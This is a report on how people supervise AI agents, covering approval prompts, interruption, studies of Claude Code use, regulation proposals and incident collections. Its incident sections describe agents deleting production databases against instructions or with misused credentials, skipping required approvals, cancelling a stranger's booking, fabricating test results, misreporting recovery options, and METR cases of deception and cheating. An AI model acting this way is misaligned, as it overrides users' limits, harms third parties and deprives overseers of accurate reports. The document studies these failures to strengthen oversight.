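Auto mode began as a research preview for business teams. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, while large organisations and anyone using Claude Code through a cloud provider still had to turn it on. On October 22, Anthropic announced that from the following week it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before their default changed. The company's published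 tests concern Claude Code, so they provide little evidence of how well the classifier judges an agent that handles someone's correspondence, where much of the potential harm depends on what a message says and who receives it.

Claude Code users can switch modes with Shift+Tab in the command-line version or from a menu in the desktop app. A default that a user has pinned stays in place, though some users who chose another default may get a one-time invitation to switch. Administrators can set everyone's default with the "defaultMode" setting or forbid auto mode with "disableAutoMode". Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

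### Reviewing a plan

Plans give people fewer decisions to make, at a time when they are already thinking about the task. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent with an editable plan, suggests that planning together could clarify vague requests and draw on what the user knows, so that less goes wrong later. These were expectations rather than results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar motive among 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, who put effort into plans because correcting a design is easier than correcting finished code. The developers also broke jobs into small pieces that they could check separately, and some wrote a few lines of code to show the agent what they meant.

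The developers struggled most with how much detail to give. An agent may fail to infer what a colleague would find obvious, but spelling everything out can take as long as doing the work. When reviewing the result, several also treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. This is risky because an agent can depart from an approved plan, and may lose parts of it when its context is compacted.

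Experiments on plan review have mostly measured what people think of it. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a planning feature for spreadsheets with 24 people. The feature changed how they exchanged information with the AI and improved their view of the collaboration, but a better impression doesn't mean they caught more mistakes. The researchers' findings also went into Microsoft's own product. Six people who tried an early version of the tool in *Plover* (2026) had trouble with the display. A revised plan could look like an addition to the old one, and changed step numbers made the two hard to compare.

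A plan also leaves out details that don't exist yet. In the design tested in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit the steps before work began, and the agent filled in each action's details only when it reached that step. A user who approves "pay the deposit" has agreed to a payment without seeing the amount. If the amount matters, the user needs at least one later check. Users may welcome this, since Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end.

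### Decisions worth a person's attention

An agent should ask for approval when an action would either be hard to undo or affect someone else, and the right answer depends on something the user knows. Actions that are plainly dangerous in any context are better blocked, since people approve too many of them. The agent seldom needs to interrupt the user before reading a file or making a change that the user can easily reverse.

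The dinner agent changes something outside the conversation five times, but it needs to ask the user only twice. After step 13, when it has found that the only table on Wednesday is at half past seven, it can ask whether to book it, pay the $80 deposit and give up Friday's reservation. After step 17, it can show the user the message and the list of recipients for approval. It can change the calendar without asking. Two questions at half a minute each are reasonable, but a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes at the 33 seconds each that people took with Hossain's best version.

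These prompts should show the exact amount and recipients, any limit the user set, and whether the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether it can be undone because their participants considered this when deciding on requests. The harness should take the details from the action itself, not from the agent's description of it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, warn that agents might subtly nudge users towards approval.

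An "always allow" permission should also have limits. When Matt Robb let his agent message buyers, that permission also covered accepting an offer and giving out his address. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limited each such permission to particular resources or circumstances, so that people could avoid repeated prompts without approving everything the tool could do.

A refusal needs a clear scope too. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach still did what he had refused. Someone who declines a deletion should say whether they object to that particular command or to any deletion of those files. They can test beforehand whether the agent follows a refusal by declining its request to delete a disposable folder, telling it to continue with the task,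 and then checking whether the folder is still there.

Teams can test their own attention much as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing the text of an approval prompt with a request that people should refuse, and making sure that approving it runs nothing. If most people approve it, asking them to be more careful is unlikely to help for long. The team would do better to show fewer prompts and block that kind of action in software.

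## Watching, redirecting and interrupting a running agent

With permission prompts, the harness determines when the user can intervene. A user who watches the run can step in at any moment and object to things no prompt would cover, such as a search for restaurants in the wrong part of town. This helps only if the user notices the problem before the agent acts on it and the agent then changes course.

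### The controls

Many agents show their progress as a running list of actions, often with the plan and the model's stated reasoning. Feng and colleagues, whose proposal to regulate agents' interfaces draws on 22 existing systems, warn that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms people. The stated reasoning may differ from what led the model to act, so it is safer to rely on a list of actions that the harness itself records than on the agent's commentary.

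A pause button halts the run until the user lets it continue. Redirecting means sending a new instruction while the agent works. The model receives new text only when the harness calls it again, so an instruction that arrives while a tool is running cannot change what that tool does. The instruction can take effect no earlier than the next step.

In a takeover, the user does part of the work directly. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, allowed this. The dinner agent's user could take over at the payment form, type in the card number and hand the browser back, so the agent would never handle the card. The agent would have to look at the page again before continuing, because the user would have changed it.

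Some agents also have a "watch mode" for email, banking and other sensitive sites, where they work only under the user's direct supervision and take in less information than usual. ChatGPT's agent, for example, stops taking its regular screenshots. Feng and colleagues compare watch mode to Tesla's driver assistance, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't make them pay attention.

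The agent can also stop and ask the user a question. This is the only one of these controls that works when nobody is watching, but it depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. For example, if the dinner agent finds no table at seven, it might book one for half past seven without asking.

### What happens to half-finished actions

Designers have to decide whether an agent interrupted in the middle of an action should stop at once, finish the current step or undo what it has done. The best choice depends on the action.

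Suppose the user presses pause while the dinner agent is paying the deposit. If the harness cuts the connection immediately, the restaurant may already have taken the $80, but the agent has no record of it and may pay again when the run resumes. The harness should instead let the payment finish, record the result and stop before the next step, cancelling Friday's table. If the agent is writing to the seven guests one at a time, it should stop at once, since every further message adds to the confusion. The user then needs to know which guests have already received a message.

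The harness must cancel everything queued under the old plan, whatever happens to the current step. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), which is about the servers that run agents' models, gives the example of a user who interrupts a coding agent to tell it to keep the existing API (the commands through which other programs use the software) and change only the code behind it. Text the model has prepared for the old plan must no longer reach the user, and the server should stop working on it. But the agent has already read the project's code, which the new plan needs too, so discarding that work would waste time. The paper's solution is to stop the old plan from affecting anything further while passing on any work that is still valid.

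The same principle applies to an agent's actions. If the user asks for somewhere nearer the station while the booking form is open, the dinner agent must not submit the form. It can keep the guest list, the nut allergy and the free evenings it has found. Before letting any agent resume, the user should check which actions finished, which never started and which are uncertain. The uncertain ones need to be confirmed with the restaurant or other service involved, because the agent may not know whether they finished.

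### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents on its models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the API data they could see only individual tool calls and could not link them into runs, so they took a random sample of 998,481. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying conversations, and Claude sorted the data, for example by task complexity and whether a person seemed to be involved.

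The study measures turns, the stretches of work between the moment an agent starts and the moment it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute can miss a whole turn. Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly as the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause. It suggests that heavy users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

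People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise agents differently rather than less. Newcomers who check every action beforehand seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and the figures would be hard to explain if experienced users had stopped paying attention. But part of the increase in interruptions may only reflect a change in how people object. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but once they turn off approval prompts, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

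The experienced users may also have interrupted more from the start because they use the agent so heavily. The comparison includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that these users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

The reasons for interrupting are also more varied than the phrase "stepping in" suggests. Claude grouped the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 completed turns:

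| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct it or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
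| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about a third of interruptions, people supplied a correction or a missing fact. In another 14%, they had what they needed or wanted to carry on by themselves. A rise in interruptions is therefore weak evidence that people were catching more mistakes.

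The study also doesn't report how far into a turn people interrupted, or what the agent had already done by then. Stopping an agent just before it deletes a folder counts the same as stopping it just after. Experienced users left roughly 91% of turns alone, but the figures don't show whether they watched those turns and were satisfied or weren't watching at all.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The table gives some reason for that caution, since 12% of the stops were requests for passwords or access that the agent needed to continue.

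The API data suggest that people are less involved in difficult work. Claude judged that a person played some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse, so the share could be much higher for agents that handle bookings or correspondence.

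### Other products, and the new default

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions cover eight widely used coding agents, although about 69% of the data come from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, slightly below Anthropic's figure for newcomers. About ten times as often, in another 45.7% of turns, they waited until the agent had stopped and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model classified these later responses.

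Waiting to object usually does little harm in programming, because a developer can discard a bad change before it reaches anyone else. If the dinner agent's user waited, seven people would already have received the wrong date. Neither study covers shopping or email agents, so they don't show whether people who use those agents interrupt more often for this reason.

Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This finding and Anthropic's can both be true, because an agent that asks in one turn in fifteen asks rarely but still more often than people interrupt. The longest turns were also similar in length, with a 99.9th percentile of almost an hour.

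Anthropic's figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default for most Claude Code users. Shortly before the change, two Anthropic employees told Willison that almost everyone at the company already used it. In the February study, people moved gradually from approving actions to watching, and had hundreds of sessions to learn to recognise problems. New users now see few approval prompts from the start. It is unclear whether people who never went through the approval stage will interrupt as often as those who did, or at the right moments.

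### Few people watch for long

Interviews give a less reassuring picture of how closely people follow a run. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked their 17 developers what they did before, during and after a run. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, and twelve used agents every day.

Before a run, some developers spent a long time on instructions and lists of forbidden actions, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. One used an agent that another team had set up and didn't know who had chosen the model. This stage also included planning the job with the agent.

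The users did very little during a run. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at the log mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a run taking unusually long. One developer had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent tended to start doing things he hadn't asked for.

The developers did most of their oversight afterwards, when they reviewed the code, and they took shortcuts there too. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, even when the agent had written the tests. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about, because they couldn't judge its work. When they sent it back to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again, since it might have changed something else.

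This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that experienced users actively monitor the agent. But the developers had deliberately given their agents small tasks, so not watching carried little risk. The interviews are also older than Anthropic's data, and most participants came from the researchers' own company. Both studies are still consistent with people checking on the agent now and then and interrupting when something stands out. Slow or excessive work, which prompted 17% of interruptions, looks much like the rough signs the developers described. People who supervise this way will probably notice an agent that is stuck, but could easily miss one that is working quickly on the wrong thing.

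Watching is also unpleasant. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied waits of between about 15 seconds and several minutes, which includes the median Claude Code turn. The researchers first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who worked with agents regularly. Ten said they often watched to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they found the displays hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven also used the waits for other work, which often kept them away longer than they intended. They couldn't predict whether a run would take five seconds or an hour, so they had to keep checking on it.

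The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent that reads the run as it happens. It picks out decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user, such as the formula an event planner uses to calculate how many dishes to prepare. It also suggests directions to explore. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can ask it questions or draft their next instruction without disturbing the run.

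Sixteen people tested Sidecar, each working both with and without it. The panel reduced the share of waiting time they spent in other browser tabs from 35% to 13%. Participants felt more involved in what the agent was doing, and six noticed unwanted decisions while it was still working. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one he wanted and intervened. When he worked without Sidecar, he hadn't understood what the agent was making until he saw the finished screen.

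Participants also found the work more mentally demanding with the panel, giving it a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 without it. Some paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent. Each person had only about an hour in the laboratory, and five said novelty had added to their interest. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the experiment shows that people followed the work more closely but doesn't show how many more mistakes they would catch. Even so, a short list of decisions seems a better use of a user's attention than a full log, particularly for people without a technical background. One interviewee said of her agent, "I don't know what it's doing," and explained that she basically trusted it.

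### Whether the agent changes course

Even when a user notices a mistake in time, the agent may fail to act on the correction. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees found that an agent "doesn't get back on track" after new instructions, so he stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a map service and a discussion forum. Six models from 2025 each started with an incomplete or mistaken request. When the agent had taken about 60% of the actions the request required, the user added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a condition.

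When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 91 of the 165 tasks, but it would have completed only 22 without the new information. Mistral Large 3 did worst, completing about 23%. Corrections mattered even more, since most models almost never succeeded without them. Withdrawing a condition made less difference and mainly helped the agent finish sooner.

These scores don't show how much harm the interruption itself did, because the comparison runs never received the new information. An agent that failed might also have failed with all the information from the start. Newer models would probably score higher, so a more durable finding may be how quickly the agents adapted. Most of those that succeeded did so within about ten actions of the new message, and giving them more time helped little. When an agent failed both with and without the update, it usually used more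 text after the update before stopping. A user whose agent is still struggling ten actions after a correction may therefore do better to stop it and start again with a complete request.

The experiment scored only whether the agent finished the task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them, and propose measuring "steerability", how well an agent responds to human control during a task. The user intervenes at a point in the run where a person could usefully step in, such as a choice between two approaches. An evaluator then scores how similar the agent's subsequent path is to the one the user wanted. The agent's steerability is the average score over many interventions. A second score compares the points at which the agent offers the user a choice with those an expert would have picked.

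Suppose the dinner agent has checked one restaurant's entrance, and the user asks for somewhere nearer the station. The user wants the agent to search again near the station, keep the same evening and guest list, and check the new entrance for steps. One agent does exactly that. Another rereads the whole mailbox before it searches, and a third books the first restaurant. A test of the final result would score the first two agents equally, but the first is more steerable because it made the change and kept the earlier work.

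The proposal's weak point is that Wang and colleagues don't specify how to measure similarity. If the measure counts matching steps, an agent that follows the desired path for 19 steps out of 20 but cancels Friday's reservation too early would score 95%, while an agent that finds an equally good path the evaluator hadn't thought of would score badly. A practical version would have to give more weight to actions that are hard to undo and accept more than one good path. The proposal also includes no measurements, so nobody can yet use it to compare products.

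Users can run a rough version of this test themselves on a task that doesn't matter. Before starting, they write down a change they will request halfway through, which finished work should survive it, and which actions the agent must not take afterwards. They then request the change and compare the agent's log with their notes. It also helps to interrupt the agent once while it is only reading and once while it is changing a disposable file, because it may handle the first interruption well but leave the file incomplete or damaged after the second.

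### Regulating the controls

Feng and colleagues propose that governments require certain controls in agents' interfaces. They point out that law in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada already requires marketing emails to include a one-click unsubscribe button. They suggest six candidates: visible plans and actions, a way to interrupt or take over, watch mode, rules that users can set, memory that users can edit, and a display showing whether the agent's sandbox is still secure. Many companies already provide some of these because they make products easier to use, but without regulation a company could remove them for convenience or because a trial version without them sold better.

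They would start with the controls that companies have least reason to build, such as the sandbox display. A pause button may still deserve priority, even though companies have a commercial reason to build one. The AI Agent Index found four autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them, so that incentive evidently isn't always enough.

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular forms of interaction. Its main example is a rule requiring people to approve every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval prompts supports it on this point. It also agrees that people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene effectively, which is close to what Feng and colleagues want from interruption and takeover.

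A rule about results could reconcile the two positions. For example, a law could require that once a user presses pause, the agent starts no new action outside the conversation and the product lists what the agent has and hasn't finished. Feng and colleagues want AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that required controls behave as expected. An evaluator could test whether a product meets this requirement, but it would be much harder to test whether anyone was paying attention.

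The EU AI Act already contains duties of this kind for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behaviour, and intervene or stop it safely. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. An agent that books dinners or edits ordinary code would generally fall into neither group, so its users will still depend on the controls the company chooses to provide.

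## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Pausing an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones, such as cancelling a restaurant reservation for Friday. Public databases of AI failures contain many cases in which people stopped a system too late, could not stop it at all, or could not repair the damage.

### What the reported failures look like

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University classified 695 incidents involving agents. They started with the 3,754 records that two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, held on 17 June 2026. They searched these for 98 products by name, for incidents tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then read the linked news reports and excluded 135 incidents where the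 system wasn't an agent, 52 where nothing had gone wrong, and 68 where the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and the people around it.

The researchers also checked 280 of the records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the collection, all of which fit the existing categories. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant cases in all, so the 695 collected cases are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones in the two databases.

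To build the categories, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. This produced 12 failure modes in three stages, and one incident can involve several modes. Seven concern people's ability to see, limit, stop or reverse what a system does. Two others occur during the interaction, when people don't know they are dealing with an AI (88 incidents) or can't tell where its information came from (224). The remaining three develop over time, as the agent drifts from its purpose (56), its authority spreads beyond what the user granted (44), or people come to depend on it (54).

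The researchers also classified 453 incidents as low autonomy, because a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, because the agent led while people delegated, approved or observed. They define agents broadly, so the low-autonomy group includes incidents involving smart speakers and chatbots.

| Failure mode | Low | High | When a person takes part at each step | When the agent works alone |
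|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | The user misses one action or setting | The user can't follow a series of actions, or see what is queued |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Corrections in the conversation don't work | Limits set beforehand don't hold, or the only control is to switch everything off |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | One output goes beyond the request | The agent takes actions nobody requested, or involves other people |
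| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Someone relies on a wrong output | The agent builds further steps on its own mistake |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | The output reaches its audience at once | The agent finishes before anyone can react |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | The system carries on after the user objects | The run carries on after the user tries to stop it |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | A correction doesn't last, or the company refuses it | The action destroyed what a reversal needs, or affected someone else |

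These figures count reported cases, so they don't measure how often agents fail. A deleted company database is more likely to be reported than a duplicate calendar entry. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. Still, people had no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy cases, compared with 1% of the others, even though boundary violations make up about 38% of the cases in both groups. Part of that gap follows from how the groups are defined, since a person who takes part at every step can usually ignore a bad answer.

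A user can discard some AI mistakes, but others take effect before anyone catches them. An image tool asked to make a student's headshot look more professional lightened her skin, and she could discard the picture. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31. The consultancy Deloitte missed invented references in a report for the Australian government, and an academic spotted them after it was published. A coding agent from the start-up Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

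Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form failures take, not whether they happen. Their data can't establish whether lower autonomy prevents failures, because the collection leaves out runs that went well, and most of the low-autonomy cases involve different and often older products rather than the same agent with less autonomy. Requiring approval at each step may well prevent many failures. The study does give good grounds for the more modest claim that what people can do about a failure depends heavily on the agent's setup.

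### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a company for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted the live production database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and also fabricated data and test results.

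The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version, so he couldn't restore one. He later wrote on X, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer was probably a guess. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

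The freeze was only text in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent in development should never have been able to delete production data, and the company began automatically separating development and production databases that weekend. Replit's documentation now describes a production database for the published app and another for the editor, so changes during development don't directly modify live data. If the databases had been separate, the agent could have destroyed only test records when it ignored the freeze.

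However, the test and live databases have to be actually separate. In July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran the project's tests and then cleaned up by emptying the users table. The address labelled as the test database pointed to the live one.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data and the backups on the same storage volume in nine seconds, with a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

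An account on the aggregator Bubbles explains how this was possible. The agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, when a credential failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it could also delete production volumes. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and it kept the backups on the same volume.

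Nobody could reasonably have interrupted this. A prompt before the call might have helped if it had made clear that the volume held live data. A token that worked only for domains would have been more reliable, because Railway would have rejected the call. A recent backup with another provider would have made the deletion much less serious.

Crane describes the agent's later explanation as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot itself, and says that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped with the recovery after Crane's post had drawn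 wide attention, but a small company can't plan on getting that kind of help.

### An agent with an engineer's authority

Amazon required two people to approve a change to a live system, which looks like a stronger safeguard than any of these. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025 its coding agent Kiro skipped the second approval while fixing a bug, because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down in mainland China for about 13 hours. By their account, this was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

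The engineer's access suited the engineer's job, but nobody decided that a program should have the same access. Kiro needed its own identity, as in Vuppala's design for Emily's dashboard request, so that the live system could block its changes until two people had approved them. Asking the engineer for approval in a prompt would have helped less, because one person would still have made the decision.

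### The gym waitlist

Andrew Bird, who works in AI in Melbourne, wanted to stop competing for places in a popular exercise class, so he had an OpenClaw agent running on Claude book them for him. The agent found that the gym's booking system accepted bookings months earlier than the rules allowed. Bird was also fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place and that Bird was now third.

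The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that when Bird told the agent to reverse the change, it answered, "Bad news. I can't add them back." The booking system let anyone cancel anyone's place, but it checked who was asking before it made a reservation or added someone to a waitlist, so the agent could not rejoin the list as the stranger. Even if the stranger rejoined, they would start at the back.

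Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the place before or after Bird asked about moving up. The Next Web, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, says it did so before, as a test of what it could do. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) says it was after. The story rests largely on Bird's own account, and SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a BBC report, says he has since deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview. The order affects how much blame Bird deserves. The security researcher Florian Roth argues that Bird invited the result by asking for something no legitimate feature offered, but this argument is weaker if the agent had already acted.

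The gym's software should have refused the cancellation, which would have stopped any agent or person who tried it. Bird could also have required approval for any action that affected another member, provided that the prompt said so plainly. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* suggests telling agents to use only the options an ordinary user has and to leave other people's bookings alone. This instruction is worth including because it is easy to add, but according to the article, a sentence in a prompt won't solve the wider problem.

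### Why some actions can be undone

A program can restore an earlier state only if something has saved it. When a mail service moves a message to the trash, it keeps the message and changes its label, so the user can restore it. When Google's Antigravity agent was told to clear one project's cache, it ran a command that wiped a whole drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. A user who gives an agent permission to delete may not know whether its deletions can be undone.

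For other actions, people can only make amends. The dinner agent can write to the guests again with the right date, but some may already have arranged a babysitter for the wrong one. Once an action affects another person, undoing it generally requires their cooperation.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat reversibility as a property of what an agent is permitted to do, since nobody can later add an undo button to an action that destroys its own record. In the gym case, for example, removing the check that stopped the agent from adding a stranger to the waitlist would have made the system worse. The cancellation would have been reversible only if the system had held the place for a while or given the gym's staff a way to restore it.

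The order of actions also matters. The dinner agent cancels Friday's table at step 16 and writes to the guests at step 18. If it waited for the guests to agree to Wednesday before cancelling Friday, an objection would cost the user at most the $80 deposit. But the user would hold two tables for a day or so, which is slightly unfair to the restaurants and might incur a late cancellation fee.

### What to arrange beforehand

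A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't reach it. It should be in a different account, with a password or key that isn't in any of the agent's files, and the user should restore something from it once to check that it works. For family photographs, an unplugged external drive is enough. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, couldn't see which files it was removing, and lost a folder with about 15 years of pictures.

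A delay before an agent's action becomes permanent helps if it is long enough for someone to notice a mistake. An agent can have permission to move messages to the trash but not to empty it, and a hosting company can keep a deleted database for several days. Holding outgoing mail for ten seconds does little for a user who is away from the computer.

For a large job, the agent can work on a copy or start with a small batch. A user with ten thousand emails might let it archive fifty, check them, and then allow the next few hundred. The first batch should come from the real mailbox, because in Summer Yue's case the problem didn't appear in a small test inbox.

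Users also need a way to cut the agent off that doesn't go through the agent. In the Carnegie Mellon collection, people mostly regained control through an administrator, a second device or, in one case, police officers who unplugged a speaker. A short note should list where to revoke the agent's access to each account and how to stop the machine it runs on. Users can test their cutoff method by telling the agent to create a numbered file every few seconds, then cutting it off from a phone. If files are still appearing a minute later, the method doesn't work.

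### The first minutes

When an agent is doing damage, the user should act in roughly this order.

1. Cut it off from outside the chat. End the process or switch off the machine, then revoke the agent's access to each service, because a run on a company's servers may continue after the user closes the window.
2. Protect what is left. Don't empty the trash, pause any automatic syncing that might copy the damage elsewhere, and avoid saving new files to the affected disk. Save the log and the conversation before rolling anything back, since The Stack quotes Replit's explanation that its rollback also reverses the AI's conversation context.
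3. Recall what is already under way, such as scheduled messages and orders. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping the bot didn't bring back those on the road.
4. Find out what changed from the services' own records. The agent's account may be wrong, as Lemkin discovered.
5. Restore into a separate copy if possible, check it, and only then replace the damaged version. Contact the provider early, because it may have copies that customers can't see.
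6. Tell the people affected what happened and what they may need to do.
7. Before reconnecting the agent, remove the permission that made the damage possible.

Asking an agent to repair its own mistake gives it another chance to make things worse. A new session with read-only access can still help list what has changed.

### When an agent hides what it did

An agent's report can also be deceptive, not just mistaken. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Mint still gave that figure in October, dating it to May 2026. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Both appear in 25 of the cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

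None of the 44 cases involved an agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is reassuring for users who keep and read logs, but cases where an agent did erase the evidence would be the least likely to reach the list.

The collection is even weaker evidence about everyday use than the Carnegie Mellon one. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from documents Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic accounts for so many partly because it published detailed accounts, so the list can't be used to rank developers. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

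### People who never used the agent

The person who lost first place on the gym's waitlist had no settings to change and no log to read, and apparently nobody told them what had happened. Other people find out but can do little about it. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent, after getting access to the software engineer Chris Boyd's iMessage account, sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. Another agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer in a blog post after he rejected its code. The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building could at least leave Robb a bad rating.

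Wang and colleagues point out that users give consent, receive warnings and request repairs through the agent's interface, but the people the agent harms often don't have access to it. The incident databases don't record who was harmed or whether anyone could reverse the harm, so it is hard to tell how often people without that access got any remedy.

The law offers them no clear remedy either. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. In Australia, responsibility might fall on the user, the maker of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the faulty booking system, depending on what the user had authorised and which risks were foreseeable. Someone who acted recklessly or a business that supplied a defective service could be liable under existing law, but Delaney calls this an unknown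 area. A lost place in an exercise class is also probably too small a loss to justify a lawsuit.

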